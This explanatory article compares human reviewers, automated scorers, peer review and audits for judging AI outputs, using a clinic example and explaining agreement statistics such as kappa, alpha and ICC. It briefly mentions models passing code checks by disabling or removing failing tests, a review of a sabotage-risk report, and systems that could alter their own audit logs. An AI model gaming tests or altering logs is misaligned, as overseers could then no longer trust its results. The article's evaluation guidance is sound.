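# Who should evaluate AI outputs: human reviewers, automated scorers, peer review and audit compared

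## What does it mean to evaluate an AI output, and who can do it?

Evaluating an AI output means judging something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a document, computer code or the result of a task. Organisations do this to decide whether an answer may go out to a customer, whether a new model is better than the one it would replace, and whether to believe a developer's claims about its product. The judgement can come from people who work for the organisation (human review), a program (an automated scorer), practitioners in the same field who read submitted work (peer review), or an independent party who examines the underlying evidence (an audit).

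A clinic might use an AI model to answer 10,000 written questions from patients every month about medicines, symptoms, test results and appointments. The clinic would want to know whether the answers are correct and safe. Eventually, a patient, an insurer or a regulator would also ask how the clinic can tell.

### Outputs, verdicts and reference labels

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. A score places an output on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and a ranking puts two or more outputs in order. A ranking is often the easiest to give, but it doesn't show whether even the best output is good enough. For example, one answer about a child's fever can be better than another even though both are dangerous.

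Every verdict also depends on a criterion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write an evaluator as a function J(x, c) = y, where x is the output, c is the criterion and y is the verdict. A curt but accurate reply can pass when c is accuracy and fail when c is tone. A rater is the person or program that acts as J.

Judging one output is a different task from judging the system that produced it. A patient who asks about a rash needs that one answer to be right, while the clinic's director wants to know how often the model is right, which a sample can estimate. Suppose reviewers read 200 answers drawn at random from the month's 10,000 and pass 184. The estimated pass rate for the month is 92%, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate is likely between about 88% and 96%. This helps the director decide whether to keep the model, but it doesn't help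 the patients who received the 9,800 unread answers, because about 780 of those are probably bad and the sample doesn't show which ones.

The director may also care about questions that no patient has asked yet. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

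Testers check a rater's verdicts against reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. A reference label is often the majority view of several experts. Suppose three doctors read an answer about combining two medicines, and two of them call it unsafe, so the label is "unsafe". If the third doctor was right, the label is wrong, and a rater who agrees with that doctor is marked wrong. For the criteria they study, Chen and colleagues treat the correct verdict as a fact about a claim and its evidence, and human annotators as the means of finding it. Caban (2026) concludes in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement with a human reference measures consistency with that reference rather than absolute correctness.

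### Checkable outputs and outputs that need judgement

A mechanical procedure can confirm that some outputs are correct. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from what came before by one of a fixed list of rules. Checking a proof this way takes no mathematical insight, and anyone who runs the checker on the same file gets the same result. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

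Code comes close to this. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The verdict is again mechanical, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. A model can also pass in a way the testers never intended. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists disabling or removing failing tests among the loopholes evaluators should look for.

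For most of the clinic's answers, no procedure can separate the acceptable replies from the rest. When a patient asks whether to worry about a headache that has lasted three days, many different replies would be acceptable. Their quality depends on what the patient left out, how much alarm the symptoms justify and whether a frightened reader will understand the advice. Two good doctors can weigh these factors differently. For open-ended tasks like this one, evaluators often use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the output. A rubric breaks one large judgement into smaller ones, such as whether the reply names the warning signs that call for emergency care, but someone still has to make those judgements.

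A single output can need both an automated check and a human rater. If a reply mentions an appointment on Tuesday and then gives medical advice, a program can compare the date with the booking system, but the advice needs a rater who can judge medicine. The International Network warns that automating can skew an evaluation towards whatever a machine scores easily, and it asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

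### Reliability and validity

The vocabulary for judging raters comes largely from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) matches the AI's response to the examinee, the rubric to the test, and the judge to the scorer.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same output agree. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) ties reliability to freedom from random error, and has separate entries for consistency between raters and within one rater who scores the same work twice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the word in the engineering sense, where a reliable system performs without failure. A model can be unreliable in that sense even if its raters agree perfectly. Validity is whether the rating measures what it is supposed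 to measure. The glossary ties validity to a particular use of a score, so a rating of politeness may be valid for choosing the clinic's tone of voice but useless for finding unsafe answers.

A rater can be consistent without being correct. For example, a clinic's database might use 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, while a misprint on the reviewer's instruction sheet reverses the two. A reviewer who reads carefully and judges every answer correctly would still enter the wrong number each time. The reviewer would enter the same wrong number for the same answer a month later, and so would a colleague using the same sheet.

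A handful of answers with known labels would expose the misprint, but a rater who passes everything is harder to catch. If 9,200 of the 10,000 answers are good, this rater is right 92% of the time without reading any of them. Chen and colleagues compare such an evaluator to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and they set two conditions for validity. The verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, such as rewording the advice, and must change when an edit does, such as replacing "twice a day" with "ten times a day". S is the probability that the verdict stays the same when it should, and R is the probability that it changes when it should. The rater who passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0. The reviewer with the misprint has 1 on both, because those verdicts change exactly when they should, but in the wrong direction. S and R therefore cannot replace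 a comparison with reference labels.

Validity can also fail because the rater is answering the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which the rater was a large language model (an LLM judge). The study was meant to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but the judge's scoring method counted any incompatible statement, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake appeared to have made one itself. Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it.

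### The four kinds of evaluation

Three questions define the kinds: who judges, what evidence the rater may see, and to whom the rater answers.

| Kind | Who judges | What evidence the rater may see | To whom the rater answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | People whom the organisation employs or hires | The outputs, a rubric and any background the organisation supplies | The organisation that commissioned the evaluation |
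| Automated scorer | A program, from an exact-match check or software test to an LLM judge | Whatever its operators feed into it | Nobody; the people who chose and configured it must answer for its verdicts |
| Peer review | Practitioners of the same field | Mainly what the authors submit | The editor, committee or professional body that asked for the review |
| Audit | An independent party with no responsibility for the thing under audit | The underlying evidence, as far as the access agreement allows | The client and those who rely on the opinion, sometimes also an oversight body |

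At the clinic, human review could mean that two nurses and a doctor read 200 answers a month and score each for accuracy, safety and clarity. An automated scorer would check all 10,000. A simple rule could check appointment dates, and an LLM judge could apply the rubric to the medical advice. If the clinic wrote up its experience for a medical journal, peer reviewers would read the methods, the tables and perhaps a few dozen sample answers, and judge whether this material supports the paper's conclusions. They would not normally check the tables against the clinic's files.

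Suppose the clinic states that a nurse sees every message about chest pain within the hour. An auditor would draw a sample of these messages from the server logs, compare the time stamps and interview the nurses. *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways, uses the wording of the international standards to define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against criteria, carried out by people not responsible for what is being audited.

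That wording allows an organisation to audit itself, provided that the auditors are independent of the work. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguishes first-party audits, which are internal, from second-party audits of an external provider and third-party audits for certification or by law. The clinic's quality department could conduct the first, a hospital group that buys the service the second, and a regulator the third. People in AI use the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, requires an audit to have independent auditors, follow a standard systematically and examine the whole system. It concludes that much of what is called an audit is closer to ordinary evaluation.

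Evaluators differ in how much evidence they can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box access, in which an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as intermediate reasoning, and white-box access includes the model's weights, architecture and training data. The paper also lists incident reports, board minutes and staff interviews as possible evidence, none of which a rater could reconstruct from the outputs.

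Insiders and outsiders have opposite weaknesses as evaluators, so it matters who the rater answers to. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, says in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that an organisation assessing its own system benefits from access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving. Outsiders are not necessarily independent, though. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues ask that evaluators be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the model access. They also require that evaluators be able to repeat the tests and keep assessing over time. Kenya played a substantial part in a 2025 joint test of AI agents but did not control it. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili,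 while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

### Where the kinds overlap

These are roles, and one evaluation can combine several. An auditor of the clinic might run an LLM judge over all 10,000 answers instead of reading a sample. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that assurance teams already use their own AI agents to test controls continuously over whole populations. This is still an audit as long as the auditor chooses the tool and answers for the result. But the professional codes define independence by personal and financial ties, so an auditor with no ties to the clinic could count as independent while using the same underlying model that wrote the answers. The paper argues for treating independence as a matter of degree, whereas the codes treat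 it as yes-or-no. It also notes that the system under audit usually generates the logs, which the system or its host could alter.

An outside review of a developer's own report falls between peer review and audit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged whether the report's reasoning held, as a journal referee would, but it also saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and put more than two dozen questions to the company. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. This is more access than peer reviewers usually get, though much of the evidence was still material that Anthropic had prepared or chosen to share.

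The same outside firm can change roles between contracts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes for third-party assessment: to confirm a developer's claims, to add methodological independence and to supplement expertise. A firm that only lends the clinic two cardiologists to score answers is doing human review, whatever it calls itself.

### Expertise, consistency, cost and record

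Expertise, consistency and cost all matter when an organisation chooses among the kinds of evaluator. Expertise is whether the rater knows enough to recognise a good output. It directly affects validity, because a rater who has never heard of a drug interaction will miss it every time. Consistency is reliability in practice, and measuring it takes some statistics, because two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cost is the money and time each verdict takes, and it largely determines whether the clinic can evaluate all 10,000 answers or only 200.

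An evaluation leaves behind a record of how the verdict was reached. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to assess the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to replicate it. The clinic has a more immediate need for the record. If a patient is harmed in March after following an answer from October, someone will have to find that answer, the rater who passed it, the version of the rubric used at the time and the reason for the verdict.

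## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. If a nurse and a doctor read the same 100 answers and their verdicts match on 85, their agreement is 85%. This is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because two raters who pass nearly everything will usually agree, whether or not they read carefully. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a task in which one of two labels applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both pick the common label on 90.25% of the items (0.95 × 0.95) and both pick the rare one on 0.25%, for a total agreement of 90.5%. Real raters who agree on 90% are therefore doing slightly worse than chance.

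### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two raters who sort the same outputs into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose the nurse and the doctor rate two sets of 100 answers. The clinic draws the random set from all the month's answers, most of which are good. The complaint set includes many answers that patients complained about, so bad answers are much more common in it.

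| | Random set | Complaint set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 80 | 43 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 42 |
| Only the nurse passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only the doctor passes it | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the random set, the nurse passes 88 answers and the doctor passes 87. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the answers and both fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.12%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31. In the complaint set, the nurse passes 51 and the doctor 50. Chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

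The raters disagreed on 15 answers in each set, but in the random set they could have reached 78% agreement by chance. The difference between the sets is clearer among the answers that at least one rater failed. Both raters failed only 5 of those 20 answers in the random set, compared with 42 of 57 in the complaint set.

Some researchers think kappa is too low for samples like the random set, where raters agree on most outputs, and call this the kappa paradox. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that chance-corrected measures can be misleadingly low in safety evaluations, where nearly every label may be the same, and reports raw agreement alongside them. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail verdicts, it uses 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of outputs that the raters pass. In the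 random set, p is 0.875, so chance agreement is 22% and AC1 is 0.81. In the complaint set, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. Agreement is therefore higher in the random set when measured by AC1, but higher in the complaint set when measured by kappa.

For the clinic, kappa is more useful than AC1 because the reviewers are there to catch bad answers, and they rarely agreed on which ones were bad. A high AC1 would hide that disagreement. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

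A kappa from a small sample is also imprecise. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.58 for the random set and about 0.56 to 0.84 for the complaint set. The interval for the random set is wider because so few of its answers are failures.

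Raw agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated on different sets of items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a test in which raters choose between two chatbots' answers or call a tie. Raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, and a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction probably explains only part of this gap. For it to explain the whole drop from 85% to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which is too high for a test with a balanced mix of three labels. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called ties, which kappa apparently includes.

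### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa works only when the same two raters judge every output and the labels have no order. Many evaluations don't meet these conditions. The clinic might have six nurses on a rota, with each answer read by whoever is on duty, and they might score it from 1 to 5. Caban and James give similar advice on which measure fits which design:

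| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two raters judge every output, with unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters judge every output, with an ordered scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more raters, the same number for each output, with unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa, an extension of Cohen's |
| Ratings are missing, or the number of raters varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
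| Scores on a continuous scale | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement comes from comparing ratings of the same output. The expected disagreement comes from comparing ratings picked at random from the whole pool, whoever gave them. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, a common choice is the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. With two raters, unordered labels and no missing ratings, alpha is usually close to kappa. Alpha is 0.32 for the clinic's random set.

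The choice of distance can greatly affect the measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human raters on material from a legal search product, with relevance scored from 1 to 4. GPT-4o matched the human score exactly 56% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.35, its alpha was 0.70, and its score on a version of Gwet's measure that gives partial credit was 0.78. Much of the difference arises because plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. The same judge can therefore look weak or strong if a paper reports only one of these numbers.

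A negative alpha means that ratings of the same output differ more than ratings picked at random. Suppose one doctor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Half of all the ratings are 4s and half are 2s, so two picked at random match about half the time, but two ratings of the same answer never match. Observed disagreement is therefore about twice the expected disagreement, which makes alpha about −1. Cohen's kappa would be 0, because it calculates expected agreement from each rater's own distribution of ratings, and for these two doctors both expected and observed agreement are zero.

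In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to mental health messages on eight 5-point scales. On the scale for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, alpha was −0.203, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that another rated 4. Random carelessness would have pulled alpha towards zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that the raters were applying different standards or reading the scale differently.

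The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The rest comes from differences in how strictly raters score and from random error. Jafari and colleagues report an ICC of 0.269 across all eight scales, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies.

The ICC has several versions. One describes the reliability of a single rater's score, and another describes the reliability of several raters' average, which is higher. Some versions measure whether raters give the same scores (absolute agreement), while others measure only whether they rank outputs alike (consistency). If a nurse always scores one point below a colleague, the two have perfect consistency but not perfect absolute agreement. The difference matters if the clinic withholds every answer that scores below 3, because the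 stricter nurse would block more answers.

Ordinary correlation, like a consistency measure, can be high even when one rater scores systematically lower than another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

Researchers also compare a rater with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave LLM judges the same items three times and calculated alpha across the runs. Caban objects to this use of agreement measures because repeated runs of one model don't provide a second rater. The calculation still helps show how stable a judge's ratings are, but it shouldn't replace measuring agreement between independent raters. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers the first response would agree with itself perfectly.

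### Averaging several raters

If individual raters are unreliable, the clinic can average several of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, estimates how much this helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.27, roughly the psychiatrists' figure, the formula gives a reliability of 0.81 / 1.54 = 0.53 for the average of three raters and 2.97 / 3.70 = 0.80 for the average of eleven. Jafari and colleagues report 0.525 for the average of their three psychiatrists, but this doesn't test the formula, because their version of the averaged ICC is the same calculation.

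The formula can also give the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, uses it to find how many are needed for 0.75, which is 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up, where r is the reliability of a single rater. For r = 0.27, the answer is nine. The number falls quickly as single-rater reliability rises. In an earlier collection of human ratings of drawings, single-rater reliability was 0.39, and *PainterBench* calculates that eight ratings per drawing were enough for 0.84. For the clinic, moving from one reader to eleven would turn a monthly sample of 200 answers into 2,200 readings, so it may be cheaper to improve the rubric first.

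All this assumes that disagreement is random, so raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as assuming that raters are interchangeable, meaning equally reliable and equally correlated with one another. The paper applies the formula to a panel of five LLM judges built on different companies' models. Because these judges aren't fully interchangeable, it treats the result as an upper bound.

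The psychiatrists also disagreed systematically. On the scale for the AI's limits, one psychiatrist's ratings averaged 3.8 and another's averaged 2.1. In interviews, the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other accepted a referral to professional help. Averaging their scores gives about 3, which represents neither view. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would mostly reflect how many strict and lenient raters the clinic happened to recruit.

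Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. If all the nurses learned the same outdated dose, they will all pass an answer that repeats it. Their measured reliability will be high, and the formula will give an even higher reliability for their average rating, even though that rating is wrong.

### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers use several well-known scales to interpret these numbers. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most widely cited one in 1977. Klaus Krippendorff set his thresholds for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's scale for the ICC.

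| Scale | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, for kappa | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff, for alpha | At least 0.80 for reliable conclusions; at least 0.667 for tentative ones |
| Cicchetti, for the ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 or more excellent |

Similar numbers can look very different depending on the scale. Caban describes a paper that reported an alpha of 0.585 as "decent". Landis and Koch would call that value moderate, while Krippendorff would not accept even a tentative conclusion from it. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for research interviews, notes that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8 and calls the idea of a good score fairly arbitrary.

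Caban argues that the Landis and Koch scale has no special authority for AI evaluation, because it was meant for human raters in behavioural science. A more basic objection is that a fixed threshold doesn't account for how common each verdict is. Agreement between the clinic's nurse and doctor is "fair" on the random set and "substantial" on the complaint set, although they disagree the same number of times in each. James also mentions a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare a result with what repeating the rating exercise produces.

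It makes more sense to set the threshold by how serious a mistake would be. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the scores decide whether a system may be deployed. These are still conventions, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is smaller than the uncertainty in many samples. If raters can't reach the threshold, Caban advises against lowering it, since the quality they are scoring is probably not defined clearly enough to measure.

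### Testing a new rater against several experts

If the clinic wants to know whether an LLM judge could replace one of its doctors, it can compare how well the judge matches the doctors with how well the doctors match one another. This is fairer than looking only at how often the judge agrees with the doctors' majority verdict. Each doctor sometimes disagrees with the majority too, so it isn't clear what percentage to expect from the judge.

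Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this by leaving out one expert at a time. They recommend at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. At the clinic, three doctors and the judge would rate the same 100 answers. The test first sets Dr Adams aside and checks, for each answer, whether the judge's rating or Dr Adams's is closer to those of the other two doctors. Suppose the judge is at least as close as Dr Adams on 84 answers, and Dr Adams is at least as close as the judge on 90. Dr Adams is then ahead by 6 percentage points. The two counts add up to more than 100 because ties count for both.

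The judge can still win this comparison because the test gives it an allowance for being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against skilled raters and 10 against crowd workers. A statistical test then checks whether the human lead is reliably smaller than the allowance. With these numbers, the judge wins with an allowance of 20 points but not with 10. The clinic would repeat the comparison for the other two doctors, with a correction for running several tests, and accept the judge if it won at least half of the comparisons, which here means two of the three. A pass therefore depends partly on how much agreement the clinic is willing to give up to save money. For medical advice, 20 points seems generous.

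This test needs the same experts to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the LLM's rating and recalculates alpha for the whole set, repeating this many times with different random draws. The LLM passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably no more than a small margin below the human panel's. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If the doctors' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must reliably stay above 0.56.

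About 100 items are often enough for the test, but the human raters must already agree to some extent. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. That is far below Krippendorff's minimum, so an LLM judge could pass by matching doctors whose verdicts are too inconsistent to rely on.

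Han and colleagues calculate a judge's average kappa with three human raters and check whether it falls within the normal spread of the humans' kappas with one another. Three people form only three pairs, so the estimate of the normal spread is rough.

### Why matching experts does not prove correctness

All these tests reward a judge for agreeing with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a judge gets the highest possible score by always predicting the majority vote. As with any majority label, a judge loses marks for agreeing with a minority that is right. Omar and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of two groups of raters with different views. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, but when that group dominated, an LLM that followed the smaller group rarely did.

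Agreement can still be a good guide when the experts are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on everyday images with known labels, where the average person was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports using the test for tasks that people do well, but it is weaker evidence for difficult medical questions, on which doctors may share a mistaken belief. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the LLM limits any test that relies on human ratings.

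James notes that simplistic or biased guidelines can also make raters agree, even when their ratings don't measure the intended quality. If the clinic told its reviewers to pass any reply that recommends seeing a doctor, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would also pass a reply that told a patient with crushing chest pain to book an appointment for next week. To catch this error, the clinic needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as what happened to the patient.

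### How often researchers report agreement

Many published evaluations don't report the numbers readers need to judge agreement between raters. Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, most of them about evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps). Twenty-six papers reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Another 11 used a measure that didn't fit their design, 5 gave only percentage agreement, and 2 chose a suitable measure but didn't explain how to interpret it. Only 11 met all of Caban's criteria.

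The count of 26 is the most dependable of these figures. Caban classified the papers, and three LLMs from different developers did the same independently from the full texts. Alpha among the four raters was 0.834 for which measure, if any, a paper reported, but only 0.536 for whether the measure was suitable, which is below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work. Caban puts the share of papers with some fault at 80%, but the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%.

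The survey's figure of 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to cover nine topics and the main ways reporting goes wrong. Five of the papers contained no ratings of their own, so they had no agreement to report. Another weakness is that three of the four raters used to check the classifications were LLMs and the fourth was Caban. Caban asked the LLMs to quote the passage behind each classification, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

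Some of the best-known tests in the survey score each result with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. They have no second rater and so no agreement to measure, which means a missing statistic isn't always an oversight. But the rule can still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so measuring agreement would not reveal the error.

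## How far do human reviewers agree, and what does expertise add?

Qualified people who read the same AI output often reach different verdicts. In recent studies, their agreement ranges from barely better than chance to very high, depending largely on what they are judging. This disagreement also affects automated scorers, whose reference labels usually come from human experts.

### How a human review works

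An organisation needs reviewers who know the subject, and a way to check that they do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study for the developer OpenAI, tested AI models on everyday work from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other professionals from the same occupations graded the results.

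Reviewers' training usually includes practice on examples that are not part of the evaluation. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies for Jafari and colleagues first spent 90 minutes going through every rating scale, scoring practice replies and discussing where their scores differed. They then worked separately so that they could not influence each other's ratings.

Reviewers should also not know which system produced an output, but this is hard to hide completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who knew these habits could have guessed the source.

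Rubrics also need checking, even when experts wrote them, because reviewers who apply faulty criteria correctly can still reach wrong verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations for use in Japan from HealthBench, an existing test with criteria written by physicians. More than a third of the problems the team corrected were faults in the original criteria, unrelated to translation or to Japan. One rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping a medicine. Another deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions.

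When reviewers disagree, the organisation can take the majority or median verdict, ask them to discuss the case, or pass it to someone else. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians who had not prepared a case judged it independently, and a group centred on the paper's physician authors settled any differences. Each method produces a single label, so nobody can tell later whether the reviewers agreed unless the organisation keeps their original verdicts.

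### Professionals comparing finished work

Graders in GDPval saw a request, its reference files and two or more pieces of work, such as legal memos or spreadsheets. They ranked the work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it, and they explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each version with a professional's work.

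Any two expert graders agreed 71% of the time on average. A model scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so if one grader called a tie and the other a win, they count as half in agreement. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

The 71% agreement rate is hard to judge because the rate expected by chance depends on how often models beat professionals. If each had won equally often, random verdicts would have matched about half the time, and 71% would be roughly two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But some models won far less often. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who picked winners at random in that proportion would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. This probably explains part of the paper's finding that graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues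 considered chance-corrected measures less suitable because the paper's scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered scores.

A follow-up indicates more directly how often experts reverse one another. Other professionals reviewed tasks where a grader had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's. In about 23% of their ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work. In roughly 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but the human's was stronger. A grader's preference for the human's work therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5's was usable.

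The model scores are out of date. The best model in the 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, but later generations have since replaced it and its rivals. Hisada and colleagues were already testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol in 2026. The figure for human agreement may also be out of date, because as models improve, their work becomes harder to tell apart from a professional's and graders have fewer easy cases to agree on.

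### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

Reviewers can disagree often even when the question is narrow. In JHealthBench-L, two physicians read an AI reply to a patient and decided whether it met each written criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

They therefore disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, even though each required only a yes or a no. One reason is that a short criterion can't anticipate every reply. For a patient with chest pain, one criterion required the reply to recommend calling 119, Japan's ambulance number. An automated scorer applied this criterion to 54 replies and failed six because they advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department without giving the number. A physician could reasonably pass those replies because most adults know the number, or fail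 them because the criterion asks for it.

### Psychiatrists with different clinical philosophies

Agreement was lowest in the study of mental health replies. Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 prompts that varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. Four models answered every prompt, producing the 360 replies. The psychiatrists had different specialties and treated different groups of patients. They scored each reply on two scales for potential harm and six for quality.

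The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, to 0.295, for active listening. All eight values count as poor under Cicchetti's guidelines. An ICC can also be low because the outputs are similar. If all four models wrote fairly good replies, even modest disagreement would account for much of the variation. The ratings were typically about half a point from their average on a 5-point scale, which seems less alarming than the low ICCs.

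The psychiatrists disagreed to some degree on every subject, and somewhat more on some dangerous ones. The average deviation was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher figure of 0.602.

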